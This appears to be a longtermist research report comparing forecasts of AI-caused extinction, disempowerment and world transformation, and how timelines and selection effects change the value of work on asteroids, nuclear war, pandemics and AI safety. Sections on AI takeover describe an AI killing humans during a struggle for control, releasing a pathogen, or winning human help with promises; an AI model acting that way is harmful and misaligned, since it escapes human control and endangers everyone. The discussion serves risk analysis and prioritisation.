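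Two other surveys from autumn 2026 measured attitudes to AI risk. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a majority of national security experts saw the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe as at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American AI leadership. Neither result shows how likely the respondents thought a catastrophe was, because a cautious person could hold either view at a risk of 1% and a bolder one might reject both at 20%.

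### Death, disempowerment and the end of everything from Earth

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have no realistic way to regain control. They give no probabilities, but they explain that extinction needs its own argument because humans live in many places and conditions. Anyone predicting extinction has to show why every scattered group would fail to survive or adapt.

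Grace's main question combines extinction with disempowerment, and the median answer is 5%. If that 5% consists entirely of AI takeovers, the chance of extinction depends on how likely humans are to survive a takeover. It is 1% using MacAskill's figure of 80% for survival, and 4% if the chance of survival is only 20%.

Other definitions exclude most takeovers. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI. The worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The project defined existential catastrophe as extinction or near-permanent collapse, such as a population that stays below one million for a million years. It would not have counted a takeover in which an AI ran a booming economy and kept a billion people alive.

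MacAskill's estimate of below 1% excludes AI takeovers, the largest part of Ord's one-in-six estimate, because MacAskill expects the AI to settle space itself in essentially every such case. He also wrote in a comment on Hutchinson's post that if a pandemic killed every human, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while Earth remained habitable.

Whether a successor species would evolve before Earth becomes uninhabitable depends on how long evolution takes. Suppose Earth stays habitable for another billion years, and a successor has the same chance of appearing each year, with an average wait of T years. The chance that none appears is then e^(−1 billion/T).

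| Average wait for a successor | Chance that none appears |
|---|---|
| 200 million years | 0.7% |
| 1 billion years | 37% |
| 5 billion years | 82% |

If humans went extinct, another technological species would probably evolve as long as the average wait for one is under about 1.4 billion years. Life on Earth took roughly four billion years to produce a technological species, but a second one could evolve from animals that already have large brains. However, we have seen this happen only once, and we could not have observed a planet where it never happened, so we can infer little from our own case about how long the wait usually is. If the chance of human extinction from causes other than AI is 3% and the average wait is a billion years, the chance that humans go extinct this way and no technological species replaces them is 1.1%, slightly above MacAskill's limit. With an average wait of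 200 million years, it is about 0.02%.

Intelligent life might also arrive from elsewhere. If it built something good in the space we left empty, the impartial loss would be smaller. MacAskill's probability would stay the same, because it concerns only life from Earth.

A commenter, Jari, asked whether MacAskill had allowed for mirror life created before advanced AI arrives, or for technologies of the next 75 years that make it much easier to destroy the world. Mirror life would be bacteria made from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. The challenge is a good one because such bacteria could also attack animals and plants, including the species that might have replaced us, and no advanced AI would yet exist to succeed us. Still, MacAskill's figure covers only events that kill all humans and also prevent any successor. A figure below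 1% seems reasonable for the dangers we know about, but it is harder to defend for weapons nobody has invented.

### How many people an AI takeover would kill

MacAskill puts the chance that humans survive an AI takeover at 80%, mainly because keeping some of them alive would take so few resources. He estimates that all of current civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, and a small surviving population would need far less. An AI could also take power without killing everyone. Some humans will survive if even a tiny fraction of AI systems care slightly about keeping them, whether out of nostalgia, to honour a promise made to win human help, or to study them.

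MacAskill originally wrote that humanity continues in "most worlds" where AI disempowers it. Another commenter, Tristan Katz, questioned this wording. Katz could imagine humanity continuing after disempowerment, but found the arguments that extinction is the most likely result quite compelling. MacAskill replied that by "most worlds" he did mean probability.

The argument that an AI would spare humans because keeping them alive takes few resources is strongest once the AI is secure. During the struggle for control, humans could still build a rival AI or damage data centres, so an AI might have a reason to kill them that outweighs a slight preference for keeping them alive. It could also cause extinction by accident if it released a pathogen to end resistance. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has guessed that a takeover would lead to extinction in about a quarter of cases, which is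 close to MacAskill's 20%, but also that it would kill about half of all living people on average.

An average death toll can mislead when the likely outcomes are extreme. A commenter called Linch thought an AI takeover was more likely to kill under 5% of people or over 95% than anything like 35%. If it had equal chances of killing 2% and 98%, the average would be half the world's population, which is far from either outcome. A forecast of extinction would also leave out an AI killing 95% of people, which would be the worst massacre in history, because about 400 million people would survive.

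### Forecasts of a transformed world

Forecasts of transformation also depend on definitions. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated when most of its own members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI was defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave such agreement an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median year is 2050, with a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2039. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

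The panel also estimated where AI's impact by 2040 would fall on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to an impact like that of electricity, 24% to one like that of agriculture, and 11% to one comparable to the rise of humans. The last two categories roughly match what this report means by a transformed world, so the experts' combined estimate for transformation by 2040 is about 35%. Superforecasters gave about 32%.

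The 35% figure is higher than the 20% for AGI by almost the same date, partly because the impact figures are averages, which a few high answers can raise, while the AGI figures come from medians. AI could also transform the world without meeting the AGI test, for example if it revolutionised science and engineering but still did legal work poorly.

The researchers in Grace's 2023 survey gave very different forecasts depending on how the question was worded. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. The dates should be close, since an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks. The format of the question also mattered. People who named the year when the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years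 put it 34 years away.

AI has since progressed faster than some experts forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave only a 30% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it together. The panel's median expert also expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours by early May.

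AI that automates AI research could speed up progress much further, because each improved system would help build the next. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If AI did nearly all research and development, the researchers Grace surveyed put the chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years at about even (the median answer). Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, thinks today's abilities make such a loop of self-improvement plausible but argues that we lack even a clear framework for thinking about where it would lead.

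Fewer forecasts cover the quality of a transformed world, but one concerns democracy. If AI progress is rapid, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expects about the same number of authoritarian states as now. This is a reason to worry about political power in a world changed by AI, but an authoritarian government in 2040 might not last for centuries.

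### The case for slower change

Klainerman, a mathematician, doubts that AI can keep improving itself without human direction. He argues that present systems get better at goals people set for them, and that no one could have written down a goal that would lead a machine to invent calculus. The Navier–Stokes solution doesn't settle this, because solving a stated problem is different from inventing a new field. But AI may not need to invent anything like calculus to automate most of the work of improving AI, since much of that work is writing code and running experiments.

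In their November 2026 essay, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously but still expect people and organisations to set the pace. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof in hours, but a hospital that reorganises its wards around AI may need years to find out whether patients do better.

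Narayanan and Kapoor used electricity as a precedent for the spread of AI in their 2025 essay. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and working practices. If AI spreads in the same way, even a system that could do most office work tomorrow would change most offices slowly.

This argument applies better to hospitals and factories than to AI research, where a few companies can use a new model the day it is ready. Slow adoption is also more likely to delay transformation than to prevent it. If AGI arrives in 2050 and the economy takes forty years to adapt, the world will still have changed completely by 2090. Slow adoption is therefore a strong reason to doubt the 35% estimate for 2040, but a weaker reason to doubt that the world will be transformed this century.

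### The ranges side by side

The last column shows which figures can be compared with others in the table.

| Event | Who answered, and when | Estimate | Can it be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe within a century | Ord, 2020 | 1 in 6 | Not with extinction figures, because it includes collapse and tyranny |
| All humans die by 2100, from any cause | Tournament, 2022 | 1% to 6% | Yes, with the next row |
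| AI kills all humans by 2100 | Tournament, 2022 | 0.38% to 4.75% | Yes, with the row above |
| AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | AI researchers, 2023, in Grace and colleagues | Medians of 5% to 10% | Only with the next row |
| Nearly the same event | Harvard audience, 2026 | About 50% | With the row above, but the audience selected itself |
| AI causes extinction or near-permanent collapse by 2100 | 22 people who disagreed about AI | 0.12% to 20% | Not with the two rows above, because most takeovers without mass death don't count |
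| AI causes the death of over 10% of people by 2100 | Expert panel, 2026 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | No, because it depends on the speed of progress and most people may survive |
| An event by 2100 stops life from Earth ever spreading | MacAskill, 2026 | Below 1% | No, because AI takeovers don't count |
| AGI exists before 2100 | Expert panel, 2026 | 80% | Not with the next row, which measures impact |
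| AI's impact by 2040 at least matches agriculture's | Expert panel, 2026 | 32% to 35% | Not with the row above |
| Machines can do every task better than humans | AI researchers, 2023 | 50% by 2047 | Should nearly match the next row, but doesn't |
| Machines can do every occupation better than humans | AI researchers, 2023 | 50% by 2116 | Should nearly match the row above, but doesn't |

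## How the chance of a transformed world changes the case for each risk

If AI is likely to transform the world, the case for working on other dangers changes, because a transformed society might end a threat that would otherwise last for centuries, or make it worse. Projects that would do a lot of good without this transformation may also achieve little if it happens.

### How long a danger lasts

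Suppose a danger has a 0.01% chance of killing everyone in any year. Over 75 years the total chance is 1 − 0.9999⁷⁵, or about 0.75%. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that AI transforms the world in year 10 and ends the danger. People then face it for ten years in four cases out of five, and for all 75 years in the fifth:

0.8 × 0.10% + 0.2 × 0.75% = 0.23%

More than two thirds of the risk has gone before anyone spends money on reducing it.

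The years leading up to a transformation may be unusually dangerous, however. If they carry five times the normal hazard, the total is

0.8 × 0.50% + 0.2 × 0.75% = 0.55%

If the hazard during the ten bad years were seven and a half times normal, those years would cancel out the whole benefit of the safe years after them.

| Case | Total risk over 75 years | Share of it in the first ten years |
|---|---|---|
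| No transformation | 0.75% | 13% |
| 80% chance that a transformation ends the danger in year 10 | 0.23% | 44% |
| The same, with five times the hazard before the transformation | 0.55% | 76% |

The last column matters when choosing a project. A defence that takes 15 years to build could protect against 0.6 percentage points of risk if no transformation is coming, but only 0.12 points if there is an 80% chance of one in year 10. A defence that is ready next year loses much less of its value. If it lasts only ten years, it is worth more in the bottom row than in the top one.

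These calculations apply only to risks that add up over time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) calls these "state risks" and contrasts them with "step risks", which come with a single event. The creation of the first superintelligent AI is a step risk. If it has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, people face that chance whether it happens early or late.

Asteroids fit the middle row of the table. As *Timing of existential risk mitigation* points out, the risk from them is roughly the same at all times, and building AI doesn't make an asteroid impact more likely. A good transformation would therefore only shorten the time we are exposed to that risk.

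It is less clear how the chance of a transformed world changes the case for working on nuclear war. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and MacAskill suggest that war between great powers may be especially likely in the years before superintelligence. The danger might pass once one country is dominant, or once several countries use AI to negotiate a stable division of power. Taylor doubts that faster AI progress simply raises or lowers the risk. If AI advances very suddenly, one side may become dominant before the other considers fighting, and if it advances very slowly, governments have time to agree on treaties.

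Engineered pandemics fit the bottom row best. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a similar rise in the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker, from 0.15% to 1.0%, if AI helped many more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack.

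Neither estimate is about extinction. AI that helps amateurs copy known viruses could make epidemics five times as likely without raising the chance of a virus able to kill everyone by as much. In a scenario where AI had raised the yearly risk to 1.25%, the experts expected it to fall back to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If extinction risk followed the same pattern, these safeguards would cut the bottom row's total from 0.55% to about 0.26%. A likely transformation therefore gives little reason to neglect pandemics, though it strongly favours measures that work within a few years.

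All of this assumes that a transformed world is safer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models the opposite case, in which AI runs the economy without reducing existential risk, and faster growth raises the yearly chance of extinction. In one version that chance keeps climbing as people consume more, and in another it levels off. Suppose the 80% in the middle row of the table is split into a 60% chance that the transformation ends the danger and a 20% chance that it makes the danger five times worse for the remaining 65 years. The total risk is then about 0.87%, which is higher than with no transformation. A 16% chance of the worse outcome would be enough to cancel the benefit.

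Even if a good transformation would end many other extinction risks, that is a poor reason to hurry towards it unless safety research is achieving almost nothing. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* starts from the guesses that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research lowers that chance by one percentage point. A year's delay adds only about 0.0001 percentage points of risk from all natural dangers together, and about 0.03 points from engineered pandemics, using Ord's estimate of one in thirty per century. On these figures, the guess about research could be thirty times too optimistic before a year's delay would do more harm than good.

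*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) reaches a different view by considering only people who already exist. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Somewhat under 1% of the world's people die each year, mostly of causes that much better medicine might prevent, so for people alive today waiting is far more dangerous than the 0.01% risk in the example. A longtermist would give this less weight, because those deaths, unlike extinction, leave the long-run future open.

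### Probability times leverage

An asteroid defence that starts working next year would protect people for 75 years in an ordinary world, but for only ten years if AI makes it unnecessary in year 10. Its leverage is therefore seven and a half times higher in the ordinary world, assuming survival is worth the same in both cases.

To compare projects, multiply each one's leverage in each world by the probability of that world, and add up the results. Suppose an arms-control programme, A, does 10 units of good in an ordinary world and 1 in a transformed one, while a plan for governing advanced AI, B, does 0 and 3. If p is the probability of transformation, the expected good is

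A: 10(1 − p) + 1p = 10 − 9p

B: 3p

A and B are worth the same when p, the chance of transformation, is 10/12, or about 83%, and A is better below that. At 60%, A is worth 4.6 units and B is worth 1.8. So someone who thinks AI will probably transform the world can still be right to choose A, even though A does most of its good if the transformation never happens.

The same rule can favour B even when a transformed world is less likely than an ordinary one. If B did 30 units of good in a transformed world, it would be better than A once p passed about 26%. The expert panel's estimate of a 35% chance of transformation by 2040 would then be enough to favour B.

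In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) used this rule to compare safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with safety work for AI that arrives in the following five decades. He reasoned that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, doubling the effort adds about the same chance of success whether the number of researchers grows from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. One more researcher therefore achieves about ten times as much on a problem that will receive a tenth as much total effort. If AI arrives early, others have less time to contribute, so work done now makes up a larger share of the total.

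Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford for estimates. Their median answers were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that late AI would receive ten times as much effort in total. The value of early work relative to late work is then

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

He also tried a model in which today's work attracts more work later, and the total keeps growing exponentially. A scenario's later date then doesn't reduce the value of working on it, because the benefit of an early start keeps growing too. The comparison depends on how much work people had already done on each problem, and the median answer was that late AI had received three times as much as early AI. The ratio falls to 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes late work about one and a half times as valuable as early work.

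Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. The estimates were few and varied a lot. One colleague expected late AI to receive only 1.4 times as much effort as early AI, while another expected 30 times as much. Using 1.4 in the first model would reverse its answer. Still, neither kind of work was a hundred times better than the other, so an excellent project of one kind could easily beat an average project of the other.

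### Early AI or late AI

People who work on AI safety still argue about how to divide their attention among different AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of capability. Many think short timelines deserve most of the attention because people can do more good in worlds where AI reaches that level soon. Taylor and MacAskill questioned that view in January 2026. They compared three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

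Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future without one would be better. Taylor and MacAskill therefore estimated the chance of a near-best future in each case, assuming no takeover happens and that near-best futures hold nearly all the value. Each cell gives Taylor's figure first.

| Chance, given that no AI takeover happens, of… | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| avoiding control of the world by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
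| avoiding other catastrophes | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| good enough values among those in power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| all of these together | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

Each chance is conditional on things having gone well in the rows above it, so multiplying the chances gives the bottom row. Taylor's figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 printed in the Forethought note, but 2045 is her lowest year either way.

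Both researchers rate 2035 highest. Taylor's reasoning about power explains part of this. If AI automates its own research by 2027, she expects fast progress and gives the United States an 85% chance of a decisive lead, with a 22% chance that a handful of people then seize control. She thinks slower progress and better preparation would cut that danger to 10% by 2035. But she also thinks China's chance of a decisive lead would rise from 10% in 2027 to 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045, and that extreme concentration of power would follow in about half of such cases. The low value of the 2045 future depends heavily on these judgements about China, which others could reasonably dispute.

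The second row reflects exposure time. MacAskill's estimate of the chance of avoiding other catastrophes falls by three percentage points between 2027 and 2045, or about a sixth of a point per year of waiting. That is far above the 0.01% a year in the earlier example, partly because he includes disasters that people survive but that leave civilisation worse off.

MacAskill thinks a near-best future is much less likely than Taylor does, but this hardly affects their advice on timing. The 2035 case is worth 1.3 times as much as the 2027 case on her figures and about 1.5 times as much on his. Someone working to prevent a takeover therefore has more leverage in the 2027 case if they can remove at least 30% to 50% more risk there. Taylor and MacAskill think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well be able to do this. Funders probably can't, because it is hard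 to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so little time. With slower progress, funders might also be able to hire large numbers of AI researchers for safety work before the most dangerous systems exist.

These ratios leave out how likely each date is. If someone thinks 2035 is three times as likely as 2027, they should aim at 2027 only if they could remove about four or five times as much risk there as in 2035.

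Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour the 2045 scenario for work on steering the future, such as preventing coups or improving public debate. This work helps only if humans keep control, and they expect that to be more likely if AI comes later. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is 70% with AI in 2027 and 90% with AI in 2045, the same improvement to the future is worth 29% more in the later case. They don't know whether larger improvements will be possible by then. People will understand the problems better, but safety researchers may have lost the close contact they now have with the leading AI companies.

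The Forethought estimates are very rough. Taylor and MacAskill write that 2027 might easily have come out best if they had made the estimates on a different day. But their argument that the value of the future matters as well as the size of the risk doesn't depend on the numbers, and people who favour short timelines often leave it out.

There is still a good case for prioritizing short timelines. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) draws on two arguments from Greenblatt. The first is that early AI is more neglected, because world leaders and many others will join the effort if there is more time. The second is that people can aim their work better if AI comes early, since they probably already know which companies, techniques and politicians will matter. The risk of takeover may also be higher if AI comes early, which leaves more risk to remove. But if a takeover were almost certain whatever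 anyone did, extra effort would achieve very little.

Following Ord, tlevin treats timelines as a wide spread of possible dates. This makes slow projects look better than they do to someone who plans around a single date. If a book will take five years to have any influence, and there is a one in five chance that AI transforms the world first, the book keeps at least 80% of its expected value.

People will make some of the most important decisions about AI before it reaches a given level of ability and others well after, for instance about how to use what it can do. The date when AI reaches that level may therefore not be the best thing to forecast. tlevin instead uses Greenblatt's rough figures to estimate how "decision importance" is spread over time, then adjusts the estimate for leverage.

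| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

In the example, a person is deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, which would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. If they expect transformative AI at the end of 2033, the options are equal, because five years of work with the degree is worth as much as seven without it (5 × 1.4 = 7). With the unadjusted shares, the degree comes out ahead by 63 to 60 for the years up to 2036 (1.4 × 45 against 15 + 25 + 20). With the adjusted shares, it falls behind by 61 to 87, because the student misses the two years when their work would matter most.

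The multipliers come from an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024 on a slightly different question, and tlevin says they could be totally wrong. But the degree is the worse choice whenever work before 2029 has more than about 1.2 times the leverage of work between 2029 and 2036. For anyone who finds the case for early work even mildly convincing, the degree is therefore worthwhile only if it would raise their effectiveness by much more than 40%. With a multiplier of three, it would have to double their effectiveness.

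Some slow projects that look useless if AI comes early, as in the 2027 case, may still do some good. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that an unfinished research agenda can direct the first AI systems able to do safety research, which might otherwise have to rely more on their own judgement. How much good these projects do would depend on whether researchers could trust those systems and had time to use them before more dangerous ones appeared.

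Given the dispute over timelines, there is no single date that everyone should plan for. A researcher who can test AI systems for dangerous behaviour next month has good reason to concentrate on the next few years. Someone designing institutions to share power in a world run largely by AI should give later dates more weight, although the evidence for that is weaker.

### Planning for a world without believing in it

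Someone can reasonably plan for a world they think is unlikely. A family going for a walk in the mountains may pack for a storm while expecting a dry day. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that a person can accept a proposition for one decision without believing it, and can reasonably refuse to accept it for another. The family assumes there will be a storm when packing raincoats, but not when deciding whether to cancel dinner.

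People make mistakes when they apply the assumption to decisions it doesn't suit. A safety researcher might think there is only a 15% chance of AI arriving before 2029 and still base all their work plans on it, because their work would have the most influence in that case. That influence would be a bad reason to stop paying into a pension, or to tell a journalist that AI will arrive by 2029. Cotton-Barratt warned that work on early AI might make the public think researchers were confident it was coming soon. If it then didn't arrive, people might be less willing to listen to warnings about later AI.

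The same mistake can distort the arithmetic. The 44% in tlevin's table is a weight for choosing what to do, and it already includes the threefold leverage. Someone who remembers it as a forecast may multiply by the leverage again in their next decision. The period before 2029 would then get 73% of the weight, even though they had learned nothing new about AI.

People can also go wrong by assuming several convenient things at once. Suppose a plan for an AI treaty works only if AI arrives late (40% likely), the United States and China both want a deal (30%), and inspectors can detect violations (50%). None of these is absurd, but if they are independent, all three hold in only 6% of cases, which a planner may forget after months of thinking about the treaty. To match a plan that works in every case, this one would need more than sixteen times the leverage.

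*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* discusses how to avoid this when the odds are bad. It is a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who thinks humanity will almost certainly fail to make advanced AI safe. In card games, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still bring a win, and a good player plans on drawing one of them. The essay recommends planning for AI in a similar way, but it distinguishes things that must go right for any plan to succeed from assumptions that only make one's own plan look better.

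If every plan for safe AI needs companies to follow their own safety rules, and there is a 20% chance that they will, that chance lowers the value of every plan by the same proportion. A researcher choosing between the plans can therefore assume that the companies will follow their rules. But a donor choosing between AI safety and asteroid detection has to take the 20% into account, because asteroid detection doesn't depend on how AI companies behave.

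Several commenters on the essay doubted that the card game was a good guide. A player knows which cards are left in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways AI might turn out well. Someone who believes their plan is the only hope may take risks that ruin better plans they haven't heard of. In the calculation, such a plan has negative leverage in the worlds where its assumptions are false. If it does 30 units of good in 5% of cases and 2 units of harm in the other 95%, its expected value is 1.5 − 1.9 = −0.4, which is worse than doing nothing.

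## The worlds that a successful rescue leaves behind

Work to prevent a catastrophe makes a difference only in a world where the catastrophe would otherwise have happened. A smoke alarm saves a house only if the house catches fire, and houses that catch fire are more likely than most to have old wiring. The houses that alarms save therefore tend to be worse than average and more likely to burn again. The same selection effect may apply to civilisations. If the worlds that need rescuing have worse futures than average, anyone who assumes that a rescue secures an average future will overestimate its value.

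*Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell, 2018) introduced this point to the debate about existential risk. Philip Trammell, an economist, wrote that neither MacAskill nor Ord had thought of it before he discussed it with them.

### Peaceful and violent worlds

Trammell's main example is our uncertainty about human psychology. Violence may keep declining, as the psychologist Steven Pinker has suggested, until people live in permanent peace. Or people may always remain angry and impulsive enough to start world wars, however favourable their circumstances. In the extreme case, the future is very good if people can become peaceful and worse than no future at all if they can't. A war that ended humanity would then mostly prevent bad futures, and Trammell compares it to a fuse that cuts the power before a house burns.

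This could reverse a priority. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70% chance that people can become peaceful, which makes the future worth 100, and a 30% chance that they can't, which makes it worth −100. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either kind of world, so deflecting one saves a future worth 40 on average. Now suppose nuclear war would end humanity in 2% of the peaceful worlds and 20% of the violent ones. Out of 1,000 worlds, war would destroy 14 peaceful ones and 60 violent ones, so preventing all those wars would save 74 futures worth about −62 on average.

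With numbers like these, someone who cared only about the long run would support asteroid detection and oppose the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to prevent nuclear war. But the calculation leaves out the billions of people the war would kill, and its result depends on the future after a prevented war being worse than no future at all. In Trammell's milder version, both futures are good but one is better, so the selection effect changes only how much effort each risk deserves.

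Several commenters doubted that a war would reveal so much about human nature. One pointed out that many catastrophes would be accidents. Trammell replied that the Nuclear Threat Initiative would still disproportionately save violent worlds if any of its work aimed to prevent deliberate war, but he conceded that it might differ little from asteroid deflection in this respect. Another commenter argued that a leader about to start a nuclear war might be an unusual person, or an ordinary one in an unusual situation, and that later generations might learn to behave differently. If so, a narrow escape is weak evidence of how people will behave in a thousand years.

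### A well-run world and a badly run one

MacAskill and Trammell quantify the milder version in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). They use "Flourishing" to mean the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best feasible value. In their example, the world is either well run or badly run, and nobody knows which.

| | Well-run world | Badly run world |
|---|---|---|
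| Probability beforehand | 50% | 50% |
| Flourishing | 19% | 1% |
| Risk of existential catastrophe | 2% | 38% |
| Probability of this world *and* a catastrophe | 1% | 19% |
| Probability of this world, given that a project averted a catastrophe | 5% | 95% |

The last row comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. Here the evidence is that a catastrophe would have happened without the project:

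P(badly run | catastrophe) = (0.5 × 0.38) / (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.19 / 0.20 = 95%

Expected Flourishing was 10% beforehand, the average of 19% and 1%. After a successful rescue it is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%

Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is therefore worth about a fifth of what it first seemed. The gap is a little wider than that, because well-run worlds survive more often and so make up 61% of the worlds that survive without help. Average Flourishing among those survivors is 12%.

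The example also shows that a large risk of catastrophe can lower the expected value of the future only slightly. Eliminating the 20% risk would raise that value by only about 4%, because nearly all the additional worlds that survived would be badly run.

Tarsney's estimate of four lives per dollar is 14,000 times the figure for vitamin A supplements, so it would still be far higher after a fivefold discount. The discount matters much more when the alternative is another way to improve the long-run future. MacAskill and Trammell see no strong argument for a matching discount on work that raises Flourishing.

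Their arithmetic depends on the project averting the same fraction of catastrophes in both worlds. Suppose instead that a treaty would prevent half of them in the well-run world, where governments keep their promises, but only one in fifty in the badly run world. The treaty then saves a well-run world 0.5% of the time and a badly run one 0.38% of the time. Expected Flourishing after a success is about 11%, slightly higher than before. The discount therefore depends on where the project would work as well as on where the danger is greatest.

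Trammell's post touches on this in discussing efforts that start far "upstream", such as making people more cooperative in general. If such an effort prevents a war, it does so by making people more cooperative, which is itself a reason to expect a better future. In the comments, he made the same point about campaigns to widen the circle of beings people care about. These campaigns reduce the risk of war only if they also succeed in other ways, so the worlds they save are mostly good ones.

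One commenter thought that carrying out a rescue is itself a good sign for the future, because if people today choose to restrain malicious actors, that suggests others will do so later. Trammell wouldn't take a side, because the answer depends on whether people should treat their own choices as evidence about the world, and decision theorists disagree about that.

### When danger and value rise together

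MacAskill and Trammell also give a case where the correction goes the other way. Nobody knows how much ability the best possible algorithms could get out of a given amount of computing. If they could get a great deal, AI could become dangerous very quickly, which makes a takeover more likely. But a civilisation that avoided the takeover could create more value with every computer it built.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that very efficient algorithms have a 50% chance of being possible. If they are possible, the risk of takeover is 30% and a surviving future is worth 15. If they aren't, the risk is 10% and a surviving future is worth 5. The two values average 10, but three quarters of the averted takeovers would have happened in the world where these algorithms are possible, so a rescue saves a future worth 12.5 on average.

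MacAskill and Trammell think the argument about badly run worlds is stronger on balance, because they don't know how closely efficiency is tied to either the danger or the value, though they accept that this is debatable. Another reason to favor their view is that an upward correction can at most double the value of a rescue, while a downward correction can remove nearly all of it. This assumes two equally likely worlds, neither worse than nothing, so that the better one can't be worth more than twice the average. The upward limit is higher if the better world is less likely, and would be tenfold if that world had a 10% chance.

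### Asteroids, wars, pandemics and AI

The size of the discount depends on how much more likely a given catastrophe is in a badly run world than in a well-run one. The table still uses the Flourishing figures of 19% and 1%, and the assumption that a project works equally well in both worlds.

| Chance of the catastrophe in the badly run world, compared with the well-run one | Expected Flourishing after a rescue |
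|---|---|
| Half as high | 13% |
| The same | 10% |
| Twice as high | 7% |
| Five times as high | 4% |
| Nineteen times as high | 1.9% |

Asteroids belong in the second row, or very close to it, because bad government doesn't put them on course for Earth. If one would have hit us without a particular donor's money, that is slight evidence that governments neglect obvious dangers, but a government can neglect asteroids and still do most other things well.

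Nuclear war should rank lower. A world whose great powers come close to destroying each other is probably bad at settling disputes, and it will have more disputes to settle. Accidents weaken Trammell's argument about violent psychology, but they don't remove this correlation. A faulty warning system that nearly starts a war is a sign of carelessness, and careless governments may also manage the rest of the future badly.

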